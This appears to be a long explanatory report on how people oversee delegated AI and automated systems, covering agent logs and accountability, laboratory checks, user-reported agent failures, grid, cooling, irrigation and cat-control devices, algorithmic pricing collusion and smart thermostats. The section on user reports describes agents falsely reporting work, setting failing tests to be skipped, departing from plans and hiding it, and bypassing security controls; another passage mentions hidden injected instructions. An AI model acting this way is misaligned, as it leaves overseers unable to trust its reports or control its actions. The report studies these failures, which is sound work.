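| A way for people to challenge an action | 1 | 28 |

The standard for "clear" was demanding. Retrying a failed task didn't count as repair, and asking the same model to check its own work didn't automatically count as independent checking. The gap narrows considerably when partial descriptions are included, with 60 documents covering records of actions, 40 covering repair and 29 covering ways to challenge an action. The choice of documents also affects the result, because researchers presenting a new agent have little reason to describe a complaints procedure in their paper. But the smaller group of other documents had the same pattern, with nine clear descriptions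 of records, none of repair and one of a way to challenge an action. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents rich in technical detail, so the counts don't represent agents in general, and only one person coded the documents.

Shi and DiFranzo's argument about logs doesn't depend on the exact counts. Suppose an agent changes two travellers' booking at the request of one of them. The airline may have a perfect record of every step, but the other traveller may not know that an agent was involved or whom to ask for a correction. Someone has to be able to find the right record and have the power to restore the booking. Shi and DiFranzo also warn that more detailed logs could expose private messages and workers' activity without helping people like the second traveller.

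### Why logs can't separate two tasks

Even a complete log may not reveal which task an action belonged to. Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, prove this for ordinary logs. Let E be the set of logged actions and D the set of delegations, each a grant of authority from a person to an agent. The missing information is a relation

R ⊆ D × E

which pairs each action with the delegation that authorised it. An ordinary log contains the account, the action, the file and the time, and sometimes a *trace*, which in this context links an action to whatever triggered it. It doesn't contain R. Two different versions of R can therefore produce exactly the same log, and nobody can tell from the log alone which is true.

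Suppose a manager starts two agents at once, one to summarise sales for the sales team and the other to draft a confidential pay review. Both work through the manager's account, so the log contains only the first two columns of this table. The other columns give two possible explanations.

| Time | Action in the log | If all is well | If something is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:01 | Read sales figures | Sales | Sales |
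| 10:00:02 | Read salary table | Pay | Pay |
| 10:00:04 | Read salary table | Pay | Sales |
| 10:00:05 | Write pay-review draft | Pay | Pay |
| 10:00:07 | Post summary to sales team | Sales | Sales |

In the harmless case, the pay agent read the salary table twice, perhaps because its first attempt failed. In the second case, the sales agent read everyone's salaries three seconds before posting to the whole sales team. An investigator can use common sense to rule out most of the 2⁵ = 32 ways to divide five actions between two tasks, but cannot rule out the second case.

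Recording each agent's name would separate the two tasks in this example, but not if one agent handled both tasks or both agents used the same helper to read files. Grouping actions by trace often fails too, because one task can set off many separate chains of actions. In two of Mishra and Sharad's three simulated types of work, a typical task was spread over 35 or 55 unconnected chains, and grouping by trace recovered only 6 and 4 percent of its actions. In the third, each task happened to form a single chain, so grouping by trace recovered all of its actions.

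One proposal is a gateway, software that sits between agents and their tools. When a person delegates a task, the gateway creates an identifier tied to that person's login and attaches it to every action the agent takes through a tool. If the agent hands part of the work to another agent, the new delegation gets its own identifier with a link to the original. The gateway also translates each tool's commands into a few common terms, such as "read", "write" and "share". It marks an action as "unknown" when it can't identify the delegation. A manager could then look up everything done under a sales task, including by other agents, and see whether a particular reading of the salary table was part of it.

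In a small trial, the gateway added 247 bytes to each record and usually delayed an action by less than a third of a millisecond. Mishra and Sharad expect both the added data and the delay to grow in large systems. Most of their evidence comes from simulated activity, and their method identifies every task correctly by design, as long as the actions go through the gateway. The simulations therefore show that the older methods can fail badly, but they don't test the new method's performance in a real company. Mishra and Sharad work for Splunk, a part of Cisco that sells software for analysing logs.

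If the sales agent did read the salary table, these records wouldn't show whether it misunderstood the task or followed an instruction that someone had hidden in a document. They also wouldn't show whether the post contained any salaries, because the gateway records the type of each action but not its content. If the agent sent the figures by a route outside the gateway, there would be no record of it. The manager would still have to find out who had read the post and what they did with it.

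### Checking an agent's work in a laboratory

Researchers often need more than a list of an agent's actions to judge whether its work is right. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) argues that they also need to know which data and earlier files support each claim. It helps to record this as the work happens. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* cites a study of microscope records in which researchers couldn't fully recover the reasons for decisions afterwards. It also cites a study of AI-run research which found that mistakes were hard to detect in the finished papers but much easier to find with full traces and code.

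In the computational biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, the lead researcher, Ryo, used knowledge of how flies walk to check an agent's work. The agent had to label each moment of a fruit fly's movement according to whether a leg was on the ground or swinging through the air. Ryo began with a simple graph of the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines didn't follow this pattern, Ryo could see, without reading the agent's log, that something had already gone wrong.

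But this check missed smaller errors. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moved data between them without adjusting the numbering could attach every label to the wrong video frame. The code would run without errors and the graph would look plausible. Someone could suspect the problem only if they knew that the task involved both languages and that the two count differently.

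The team also debated how much to tell an agent in advance. A short prompt gave it the goal and the data and let it choose a method, which made its mistaken assumptions easier to see. A long prompt supplied intermediate steps and ready-made code, but the supervisor, Rachel, worried that it might "smuggle a solution" into the test. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly better with the long prompt but cost more to run. Other users face a similar choice, because specifying more of the method gives them a better idea of what the agent should be doing but saves them less work.

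This laboratory was testing agents, not relying on them for everyday research. Its members were looking for failures and had time to investigate them, so they probably noticed more than most users would. The cases are good evidence of how a sensible check can miss an error, but not of how often this happens.

### The failures that users report

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight Reddit communities, covering January 2025 to June 2026. With an AI model's help, they identified 4,367 posts in which someone described an agent handling a task in a way they hadn't expected or wanted. They sorted the problems into 23 types. The most common were continuing to run without making progress (15 percent of reported problems), ignoring an instruction (13 percent), departing from the expected course or an agreed plan (12 percent)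 and misreporting what the agent had done (10 percent). One user found that an agent had falsely reported changing one of 15 files. Another asked an agent to make failing tests pass, and it set the tests to be skipped.

Two of these problems matter especially to people who approve an agent's plan and then stop watching. The agent may depart from the plan, and its final summary may hide that it did.

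The researchers then asked 73 experienced users to rate five types of failure each. Users rated the more serious failures as harder to notice, and they were more likely to have experienced the ones they considered easy to notice. For example, 15 of 17 people had seen an agent agree with them against the evidence, but only 5 of 17 had seen one bypass a security control, and only 1 of 14 had seen one expose private information. The serious failures may be rarer, but people can't report a failure they never noticed, so users' reports are probably least reliable for the most serious failures.

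People also often fail to recall failures unless prompted. When the researchers asked for an example without prompting, only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure of this kind. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, yet 13 of the 16 people who later read a description of it said they had experienced it. How often a failure appeared on Reddit was also almost unrelated to how many survey respondents had experienced it. The Reddit figures are therefore a good guide to which kinds of failure occur, but not to how common each one is. Programmers dominated the larger communities, and people are more likely to post about an agent that deleted their work than about one that wasted ten minutes of their time.

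People who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than people who only thought it could happen. Perhaps the experience taught them what to look for. But some of those who said it had never happened to them may have had the same failure and not noticed it.

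## Studies of AI control in farming, water, energy and conservation

Someone who lets a machine pump groundwater or poison feral cats may wait months to learn what it has done to the aquifer or the wildlife, and may have to look far from the machine to find out. A programmer can check an agent's code by running it. Researchers have tested AI control in desalination, cooling and conservation, but they mostly measured how well the machines performed, not what the people in charge understood. Their trials still show what those people could have seen and what they were likely to miss.

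### What people delegate today

In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) distinguish AI systems that need a person's approval from those that act while a person supervises and can override them. They consider a third type, fully automated systems, suitable for jobs that people would be too slow to do, such as balancing electrical loads within milliseconds. The table uses a similar division, in which "supervised" means that a system acts while someone watches.

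| Example | Role of the AI | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling power stations in Britain | Advisory | Proof of concept |
| Sorting alarms in electricity control rooms | Advisory | Demonstration |
| Spraying weeds with a camera-guided machine | Supervised | On sale |
| Cooling two large buildings | Closed-loop, within managers' limits | Three-month trials |
| Desalinating water | Closed-loop | Pilot |
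| Poisoning feral cats | Closed-loop | In use at some conservation sites |

Electricity control rooms mostly use AI to advise rather than decide. At Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO), staff decide up to a day ahead which power stations and other units should run, using an analysis with 47 largely manual steps. NESO's *Volta* describes a £1 million project, begun in May 2025, to find out whether AI could "recommend and test scenarios" for this work. In a larger project, NESO and Tapestry, part of Alphabet's innovation lab, are designing software to improve the instructions that the control room sends to generators. NESO's *The Volta programme* lists the project's products as designs, a development plan and a mock-up of the screens, so the software isn't yet running the grid. Woodhouse's *System Security in the Era of Renewables and Balancing* (2026) says the plan includes displays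 and decision-support tools for operators. NESO's *Volta Qualitative Benchmarking and Impact Analysis* mentions a timetable, running to 2028, for changes to the control room's software.

Even an advisory system could reduce what staff know. NESO hopes to add new generating units through the software "rather than requiring control room staff to be trained on their existence". Staff could then approve a schedule that includes a battery they have never heard of. NESO also expects the tool to give schedulers more time for complex scenarios, so they might understand difficult cases better but ordinary ones less well. These benefits are aims rather than measured results.

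American grid organisations describe similar uses. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, presents machine learning as a source of recommendations for operators. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) has built a tool that answers plain-English questions about alarms, and its *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026) shows a new version that also suggests basic actions. The tool gives novices longer explanations with more context than it gives experts, which might help novices learn the work as they use it.

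*Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) gives some reasons why grid operators hesitate to go further with AI. AI models produce probable answers, which may not obey the physical laws that govern electricity. Confidentiality agreements prevent access to training data, and an extreme event may be unlike anything in the data a model was trained on. Mistakes can also do serious harm, because a grid failure can cut power to whole countries, as happened in Spain and Portugal in April 2025.

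*The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, by CIGRE, an international association of power-system engineers, warns that less human oversight "can lead to a diminished understanding" of how AI affects operations. CIGRE raises this as a concern, prompted partly by experience in financial markets. Its survey of 109 participants in 26 countries, 58 of them system operators, asked where they used AI and what obstacles they faced, but didn't test their understanding.

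Water companies also seem to be at an early stage in using AI agents. *GenAI and AgenticAI for Water Utilities* (Chandrasekeran, 2025) describes how agents could adjust pumps and chemical doses on their own. In the paper's foreword, the engineer Oliver Grievson writes that water companies were only beginning to explore such agents "in basic ways".

Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Controls — Automating clean water* reports that a desalination system tested at pilot scale improved energy efficiency and waste reduction by 8 to 12 percent. The software uses a simulation of the plant, fed with real data, to detect and compensate for dirty sensors, changes in the water source and equipment failures. The eventual goal is a plant with no staff, for remote communities and industrial sites. Compensating for a fault could also hide it, as the autopilot hid the failing engine in Norman's example, so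 an unstaffed plant would need to report its corrections to someone who could interpret them.

On farms, a single machine can combine several levels of delegation. The farmer chooses the field and the herbicide and can stop the machine, but a camera-guided sprayer decides plant by plant whether to open a nozzle, too fast for anyone to approve each decision. Within days the farmer can see which weeds survived, but not whether the sprayer missed them or the herbicide failed to kill them. A record of where each nozzle opened would help the farmer tell which happened.

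### Cooling buildings by reinforcement learning

Cooling is comparatively easy to study because a power meter shows the main result within hours. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes tests of a program from Google and its AI company DeepMind at two cooling plants, one serving a university campus and the other a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The program used *reinforcement learning*, which means it improved its choices by learning from their results.

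Every five minutes the program, BCOOLER, considered about 100,000 combinations of settings, such as water temperatures and which machines to run. A group of neural networks predicted how much energy each combination would use and whether it would break any of 24 limits on later measurements. The program kept a combination only if, for every limit,

μ_c + α·σ_c ≤ u

where μ_c is the networks' average prediction of the measurement, σ_c is how much their predictions differ, u is the limit and α sets how cautious the program is. From the combinations that remained, it usually chose the one with the lowest value of

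μ_E + α·σ_E

which is the same calculation applied to energy. BCOOLER therefore favoured settings whose effects the networks agreed on, though it sometimes tried less certain ones in order to learn.

BCOOLER and the building's ordinary rule-based controller ran on alternate days for three months at each site. Luo and colleagues excluded the first two hours after each switch and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. BCOOLER used about 9 percent less energy at the university and 13 percent less at the other site. Engineers had tuned the ordinary controller before the test, so the saving might be larger in a typical building. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts this work as two live experiments, not as evidence of broad, lasting use.

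Delegating the work made the buildings' managers spell out what they knew. They could easily tell whether a given situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every rule in advance. They and the researchers settled on 59 limits on the settings, in addition to the 24 on measurements. Some of the limits conflicted, leaving the program with no permitted action, and some were so tight that the ordinary controller had been breaking them too. Luo and colleagues also used these limits to judge whether occupants stayed comfortable, so they measured comfort only indirectly.

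The researchers needed engineering knowledge to find a fault hidden by the model's accurate predictions. The ordinary controller had rarely varied some settings, so a model trained on its records could predict energy use accurately while ignoring those settings. Such a model is useless for control because it can't predict the effect of changing them. The team checked for this by altering one setting at a time, such as the chillers' temperature by half a degree Fahrenheit, and seeing whether the predicted energy use changed as engineers expected, which people who had never run a cooling plant couldn't have judged.

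Luo and colleagues did not let BCOOLER decide the order in which the chillers start and stop. That order has to balance the chillers' use over several weeks, which was too long a period for a program that otherwise dealt with much faster effects.

### Why environmental effects escape notice

Water drawn from an aquifer is much harder to trace than electricity used in a building. The effects of drawing it may appear late, fall outside the machine's sensors or add up across many sites, and there may be no comparison to show what would have happened otherwise. For example, a farm might install an irrigation controller that cuts its water use per hectare, and irrigate more land over the same period.

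| Per year | Before | After | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Water per hectare (m³) | 5,000 | 4,000 | −20% |
| Irrigated area (ha) | 100 | 140 | +40% |
| Total withdrawal (m³) | 500,000 | 560,000 | +12% |

The controller's dashboard shows a 20 percent saving. The figure is correct, but the farm is taking 60,000 cubic metres more from the aquifer. If s is the saving per hectare and g is the growth in area, total withdrawal changes by

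(1 − s)(1 + g) − 1

If water use per unit of area falls by 20 percent and the irrigated area grows by 40 percent, total use rises by 12 percent (0.8 × 1.4 − 1 = 0.12). With the same 20 percent saving, total use rises whenever the irrigated area grows by more than 25 percent.

Whether the controller increased water use depends on what the farm would have done without it. If the owner would have expanded to 140 hectares anyway, the old method would have used 700,000 cubic metres, so the controller saved 140,000. If the owner expanded only because the controller reduced the water needed per hectare, it added 60,000. The farm's records would be the same in both cases. Luo and colleagues could answer a similar question by switching controllers every day, but a farmer can't add and remove 40 hectares of crops from one day to the next. Comparing the farm with similar farms that didn't install the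 controller would help, provided their owners weren't already less interested in expanding.

The effect on the aquifer could be larger than 12 percent. Suppose the crops take up 3,500 cubic metres a hectare with either method, and the rest seeps back underground. Before the change, 150,000 of the 500,000 cubic metres returned to the aquifer, compared with 70,000 of the 560,000 afterwards. The farm's net use has therefore risen 40 percent, from 350,000 to 490,000 cubic metres, partly because the controller reduced water counted as waste that had been refilling the aquifer. Soil sensors in the field wouldn't detect this increase.

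If fifty farms on the same aquifer did the same, they would withdraw an extra 3 million cubic metres a year, while each farm's dashboard showed a 20 percent saving. Wells might take years to run low, and by then people could attribute the shortage to droughts, new crops or new neighbours. The farm could avoid the simplest error by showing total withdrawal beside water per hectare. To avoid the other errors, someone would have to measure the groundwater and combine the records of many farms.

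The farmer may not have known the state of the aquifer even before the controller was installed, but the dashboard could make the farmer more confident that water use was under control, and so less likely to ask about the aquifer.

### Which systemic risks have researchers observed?

*Artificial intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability* (Galaz, Centeno and colleagues, 2021) describes four risks in farming, forestry and fishing that arise when AI connects people, machines and ecosystems in new ways.

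- **Algorithmic bias and allocative harms:** a system may serve some people badly, for example by giving small farms advice based on data from large ones.
- **Unequal access and benefits:** those who can afford the technology may gain at the expense of those who can't.
- **Cascading failures and external disruptions:** a fault or an attack may spread through connected systems.
- **Trade-offs between efficiency and resilience:** a landscape managed for one product may become less able to survive a drought or a new pest.

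Galaz and colleagues cite evidence that many farmers already misuse precision equipment to apply more nitrogen fertiliser when they should apply less, because they hope for higher yields. They class this as *interpretation bias*, in which the system works as designed but its user misunderstands what it is for. The example also shows that more data doesn't guarantee better decisions. They also expect unsuitable advice to harm small farmers, but they don't document such harm.

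Early studies also suggest that large farms gain the most economically from AI, because they can spread the fixed costs over more land and save more on labour. Other effects on equality remain predictions, such as that equipment makers could use the data they collect to charge some farmers more or tie them to unfavourable contracts.

Galaz and colleagues cite the ransomware attacks that shut down numerous American meat plants in June 2021 as an example of disruption. The attacks show how much food production depends on computers, but not that AI caused or spread the failure. A cascade of failures that starts with an AI system on a farm is still an anticipated risk.

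The evidence on resilience is similarly indirect. Even before AI, industrial farming produced high yields of a few crops while reducing biodiversity and flood protection. Galaz and colleagues think AI could speed this up by rewarding larger and simpler farms. They acknowledge that this will be hard to test because many other things affect land use. A farmer might detect bad advice from the farm's own records, but couldn't tell from them that a whole region had come to depend on one crop or supplier.

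*AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (Galaz, Schewenius and colleagues, 2025), a later synthesis, drew on more than 8,500 publications and the judgement of specialists. Its chapter on risks, which the Stockholm Resilience Centre also published online as *Sustainability risks and allocative harms*, adds to the earlier list the electricity and water that AI uses and the electronic waste it produces. The 2021 article had deliberately left out AI's energy use. The chapter also covers language models that invent facts, and *rebound effects*, in which greater efficiency leads to greater total use. The hypothetical farm would be an example of a rebound effect if cheaper irrigation caused the expansion.

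AI's use of resources and its invented facts are established problems, but researchers still disagree about whether AI will raise or lower greenhouse-gas emissions overall. The chapter also documents geographic gaps in research. Niger and Tuvalu didn't appear in any of the publications reviewed, although Niger has one of the fastest-growing populations in the world and Tuvalu is highly exposed to rising seas. A system developed elsewhere may therefore fail in places where few researchers are checking for failures.

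### Machines that choose which animals to poison

In 2017, Cantrell, Martin and Ellis proposed that machines might manage wild land without human direction, an idea Galaz and colleagues cite as "artificially intelligent curation of wild places". People could then step back from land they now have to manage constantly, but the machine would need wide discretion. It might have to decide whether to remove a plant that had arrived from elsewhere, or whether to let a rare animal die out in one valley while it did well in the next. With fewer people on the land, fewer would notice a bad decision. The proposal is still speculative, and there are no field results to judge it by.

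The Felixer, an Australian device for killing feral cats, has much less discretion. People decide where to put it and what it should kill, and the device determines only whether a passing animal is a target. Cats are hard to control with bait because they prefer live prey, so the Felixer squirts poisonous gel onto the cat's side, and the cat swallows it when grooming.

Rickards, Read and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Felixer cat control device safe for marsupial carnivores?*, explain how the laser-guided version identifies cats. An animal must cross two sensor beams at once, at about the same distance from the device, and move at about the right speed. It must be too short to break a higher beam, and it must not block a lower beam for longer than a walking cat's legs would. Chambers, Wayne and colleagues (2023), in *Felixer™ Grooming Traps For Mesoscale Feral Cat Control*, describe the algorithm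 as proprietary, so its users know the general rule but not every detail.

The device made few errors in several early trials. *Effectiveness of the Felixer grooming trap for the control of feral cats* reports no firings in 1,024 passes by other animals, people and vehicles in arid South Australia, though the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent. Natural Resources Kangaroo Island's *Successful toxic trial of grooming traps complete* reports that devices on the island fired at 13 of 20 cats and at none of the other animals in more than 1,300 encounters.

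Pedler, Read and colleagues (2024) describe the longest of these trials in *Operational field trialling of Felixer™ grooming traps*. They used up to nine devices in the Strzelecki Desert over 30 months. The Felixers detected 17,425 passing animals and objects and fired at 11 that weren't targets: nine kangaroos, a tumbleweed and a bilby (a small threatened marsupial). Pedler and colleagues express this as 99.93 percent accuracy for non-targets.

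That percentage depends heavily on what passed the devices. The non-targets included 2,389 vehicles, more than 5,500 small rodents and thousands of pieces of debris or moving plants, which are easy to tell from a cat. Kangaroos set off the device in 0.41 percent of passes on the cautious setting and 2.25 percent on the standard one. The devices fired 304 times in all, at 292 cats, one fox and 11 non-targets, so about one firing in 28 was a mistake. This share of firings is more useful for judging where the poison went, while the percentage of non-target passes is more useful for judging the risk to the average passer-by.

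Pedler and colleagues think the animals hit by mistake were probably unharmed, because desert kangaroos and bilbies tolerate this poison well. Missing a cat was a much more common error. The devices fired at only 26 percent of the 1,144 cats that passed, partly because the designers had accepted more missed cats to protect other animals.

Rickards and colleagues ran most of their trial in Tasmania, where results were much worse for some species. They used the devices without poison, so mistakes did no harm.

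| Species | Passes | Share that the device would have fired at |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tasmanian devil | 528 | 23.1% |
| Common wombat | 25 | 12% |
| Eastern grey kangaroo | 45 | 6.7% |
| Spotted-tailed quoll | 507 | 0.2% |
| Eastern quoll | 154 | 0% |

The device identified 48 percent of cats as targets. Devils are about the same size and shape as cats and walk like them, while quolls have shorter legs or a different gait. The figures for wombats and kangaroos are based on only three mistakes each. The device also used a more aggressive setting for almost all of the Tasmanian trial, so location doesn't fully explain the difference from the desert results. Even so, a device that was very accurate among desert animals would have fired at nearly one in four passing devils, an endangered species. This is close to what Galaz and colleagues call *transfer context bias*, the error of using a system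 in a context it wasn't designed for.

Whether a mistake kills also depends on the species, so a manager who knew only the device's error rate would not know which mistakes were likely to be fatal. The dose that kills half of all devils is 4.2 mg per kilogram of body weight, so one cartridge, with 8 mg of poison, contains that dose for a devil of about 1.9 kg, which would be a young one. For eastern grey kangaroos the equivalent dose is only 0.29 mg per kilogram, so a cartridge contains it for an animal of nearly 28 kg, if the animal licked off all the gel.

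A newer Felixer uses an AI camera. In the desert trial it fired at 44 percent of cats and at no other animals, but it was available for only 601 nights. In that time, the older models would make about 1.4 mistaken firings on average and would have a one-in-four chance of making none. The newer device may well be better, but the trial can't show that it makes fewer mistakes. An image-recognition model is also harder to explain than a rule about beams and legs, so users would depend more on tests with local animals.

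The number of times a Felixer fires at cats overstates the number it kills. Pedler and colleagues tracked nine cases in which a Felixer fired at a cat with a satellite collar, and the cat died in six. During the main part of the trial, the devices fired at cats 190 times, and at least 24 of those firings didn't kill. In 18 of those 24, someone hadn't loaded enough cartridges, so the device made a loud noise but released no gel. One cat that this happened to lived near the devices for another nine months without passing in front of one again. The log would have shown a successful firing, although the cat had probably learned to stay away.

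Cats were less common where the Felixers operated, with 19 detections per 100 camera-nights compared with 46 in a neighbouring area without cat control. But there was only one area of each kind, a fence partly enclosed the area with Felixers, and cats could move between the two. Pedler and colleagues therefore found it difficult to say how much of the difference the Felixers caused. They could make the comparison only because they had 30 separate cameras, which took 3.5 million photographs.

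People learn less from the usual alternative, poisoned meat baits. In a study at the same desert site, the foxes and wild dogs the baits were meant for ate none, and birds carried off more than half, sometimes into areas where nobody had put poison. A Felixer photographs every animal it assesses, and Rickards and colleagues used those photographs to discover the danger to devils before anyone used poison at their site. Delegation improved people's understanding in this case because they could run the device harmlessly first and check each of its decisions. It also took a good deal of work, since the devices were out of action roughly 15 to 18 percent of the time and trained staff had to visit them often.

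### Seeing change that people used to miss

AI can also help people observe the environment without controlling anything. A 2025 synthesis by Galaz and colleagues describes systems that use satellite images to track changes in land use, classify vegetation and find landslides, and others that fill gaps in old climate records. Unmanned vessels can analyse sensor data as they travel and adjust their route, covering areas that would be expensive to survey by ship.

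Such systems could supply some of what the irrigation dashboard leaves out. A satellite survey could show that the farm had grown from 100 to 140 irrigated hectares, and that its neighbours had expanded too. A water agency could then multiply area by water use per hectare to find the rise in withdrawals. It would still need the farms' meter readings, and someone would have to combine them with the survey data.

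Google DeepMind funded the synthesis and employed two of its authors, so some of its optimism about AI deserves caution. But it also describes the limits of these methods. Detailed satellite records cover only a few decades, which is a short time for studying changes in soils, oceans and ice. Researchers have tested AI methods for predicting *tipping points* (thresholds beyond which a system changes drastically) mostly on simulated data. The usual techniques for explaining a model's predictions find correlations, not causes. An AI survey might show that a wetland shrank as farms around it installed irrigation controllers, but people would still have to work out whether the controllers were responsible.

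## Studies of automated prices, heating and routes, and surveys of public awareness

Automated choices about prices, heating and routes may each suit the person who delegated them but together cause a problem that nobody's records show. Similarly, fifty farms can overdraw an aquifer while every farm's dashboard shows a saving. Researchers can sometimes detect such joint effects by comparing many petrol stations or homes, which a driver or householder can't do.

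### How pricing programs learn to keep prices high

Economists call it *collusion* when competing firms jointly keep prices above the competitive level. Firms usually need an agreement to do this. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) recounts the American *Topkins* case, in which poster sellers on Amazon agreed on prices and then wrote code to carry out the agreement. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano and colleagues, 2020) used simulations to show that pricing programs can reach a similar result without an agreement.

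Their programs used *Q-learning*, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a score for every price it could charge in every situation it can remember, where the situation is what both firms charged recently. After each round, it updates the score of the price it has just charged:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + δ × best score in the new situation)

Here α sets how quickly the program revises its scores, and δ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight it gives future profit. The program usually charges the price with the highest score but sometimes tries another at random.

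Suppose two shops can each charge a high or a low price. The table gives invented profits per round for the first shop.

| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Shop charges high** | 10 | 2 |
| **Shop charges low** | 14 | 6 |

In any single round, the low price earns more whatever the rival does. Over many rounds, the programs can still end up at the high price:

1. At first, both programs pick prices mostly at random. Against a random rival, the low price earns 10 on average and the high price only 6, so both programs come to favour low prices. Neither can learn to collude yet, as *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) explains, because a rival that prices at random doesn't punish anyone for a price cut.
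2. As the random trials become rarer, each program's price starts to depend on what the other charged before. A program may then find that its rival answers a cut with a cut.
3. At some point both programs charge the high price for several rounds. Each earns 10 a round, so the score for staying high begins to rise.
4. A program that now cuts its price earns 14 once. If the rival keeps its own price low for the next two rounds, the first program earns 6 in each of them, which makes 26 over three rounds. It would have earned 30 by staying high.

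The retaliation deters a cut only if the programs value the future enough. The cut gains 4 now and loses 4 in each of the next two rounds, so it doesn't pay when

4δ + 4δ² ≥ 4

which is true if δ is at least about 0.62.

The programs in the 2020 simulations behaved in much the same way. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) reports that they responded to a rival's price cut by lowering their own prices, then slowly raised them again. A shop's manager would see only steady profits of 10 a round and could reasonably conclude that the program had found the price customers were willing to pay.

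Programs can also get stuck at high prices without retaliation. A program that stores no past prices may have tried the low price only when its rival was charging it too. It would score the low price at 6 and, if both shops later charged the high price, score that at 10. If it then stopped experimenting, it would never discover that undercutting earns 14. *Learning to Charge More* shows that high prices can emerge and last indefinitely without communication or an instruction to collude, and warns that tests designed to find retaliation can miss them. Customers pay the same whether or not the programs retaliate, though some economists would call it collusion only if they do.

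### German petrol stations

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) looked for such effects in Germany's retail petrol market, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They didn't know which stations had adopted it, so they searched each station's prices for a sudden, lasting shift towards behaviour typical of the software. Most of the shifts came around 2017.

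Stations that buy pricing software may differ from other stations in ways that also affect their profits. For example, an owner might buy it because a competitor is about to close. The researchers therefore used decisions by the brands' headquarters as an *instrumental variable*, because these decisions make a station more likely to adopt the software but should depend less on local conditions.

Assad and colleagues reported in a 2021 draft that the software raised margins only at stations with local competitors. Where two stations competed, margins rose if both adopted the software but not if only one did. Their 2020 working paper, an earlier version of the paper published in 2024, put the rise at 28 percent. If the software had only estimated demand or costs better, stations without competitors should also have gained, so the pattern suggests that the software weakened competition.

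A rise of this size would be hard for a driver to notice. If a station's margin were 8 cents a litre, a 28 percent increase would add about 2 cents a litre, or €1.12 on a 50-litre tank. Comparing the two local stations wouldn't reveal it, because both would have raised their prices.

The study can't show how the programs worked internally. They may have learned to respond to each other's price cuts, or stopped experimenting too soon. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) also discusses how competitors could end up coordinating through a shared software supplier. A manager who bought the software might know as little about this as the driver does.

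Other field studies suggest that pricing software can raise prices. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites Musolff, who found patterns on Amazon consistent with collusion without an agreement. It also cites Brown and MacKay, who showed that prices can rise for all sellers when only some of them get faster pricing technology. This differs from the German result, where one adopter was not enough. Speed may explain the difference, because a slow seller gains little by cutting its price if it knows that a fast rival will match the cut almost at once.

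### Disputes about algorithmic collusion

The simulated programs learned too slowly to explain the German result on their own. They needed about a million rounds, and German stations change their prices about once an hour, so learning would take roughly 114 years. A firm could train its program in a simulated market first, but *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports research in which collusion broke down once the programs moved from training to the market. It also finds little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices.

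Faster algorithms partly answer this objection. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, some more advanced programs learned to collude much sooner, but only in some runs. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, describes simulations by Hettich in which a more powerful learning method colluded sooner than Q-learning but earned slightly less. Profits fell quickly as the number of firms grew, but stayed slightly above the competitive level even with ten. In another experiment the review covers, a program using the more powerful method exploited a Q-learning rival instead of colluding with it. The results also depend on how much the programs experiment, since some researchers found no collusion when Q-learning programs kept trying enough random prices.

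Language models avoid the problem of slow learning because a firm can give one its goal in ordinary language, and the model can start setting prices without long training in that market. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an early experiment that tested whether such agents would also keep prices high without anyone designing them to. Researchers have since studied whether the agents' collusion would persist in real markets, where competing firms use different models and have different aims.

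Differences in patience could determine whether prices stay high. In the two-shop example, a program with δ = 0.9 would keep its price high, because a cut would gain it 4 but cost it 6.8 over the two rounds of retaliation. For a program with δ = 0.5, the retaliation would cost only 3, so it would cut its price, and both shops would lose the high price. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) studies this kind of difference in a repeated pricing game, using agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. An experiment can change one difference between the agents at a time, which is rarely possible in real markets. As its title indicates, the paper describes this form of collusion as fragile.

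That is somewhat reassuring, but only if firms choose different agents. If most shops in a town bought the same pricing agent with the same settings, collusion would be easier. No shop could tell from its own accounts whether this had happened.

### Thermostats that switch on together

Shared settings can cause problems even when machines don't learn from one another. In *Unintended consequences of smart thermostats in the transition to electrified heating* (2022), Lee and Zhang of Cornell University examined winter data from more than 2,200 homes in New York state. Utility Dive reported that Ecobee thermostat owners had chosen to donate the data, so the homes may not have been typical.

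A smart thermostat typically lowers the temperature overnight and raises it before people get up. If hundreds of owners leave the morning setting at 6 a.m., demand peaks at 6:05, according to a Cornell announcement reposted on Slashdot as *Smart Thermostats Inadvertently Strain Electric Power Grids* (2022). In a New York winter, that is about an hour before daylight, when solar panels produce nothing. Lee and Zhang found that the schedules made peak demand nearly 50 percent higher.

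Suppose 1,000 homes each run a 4-kilowatt heat pump for half an hour every morning. If their start times are spread evenly over two hours, about 250 pumps run at any moment and draw 1,000 kilowatts. If they all start at six, they draw 4,000 kilowatts. The homes use 2,000 kilowatt-hours in both cases, so on a flat tariff every household gets the same warmth for the same bill, but when the pumps start together the grid needs four times the capacity for half an hour.

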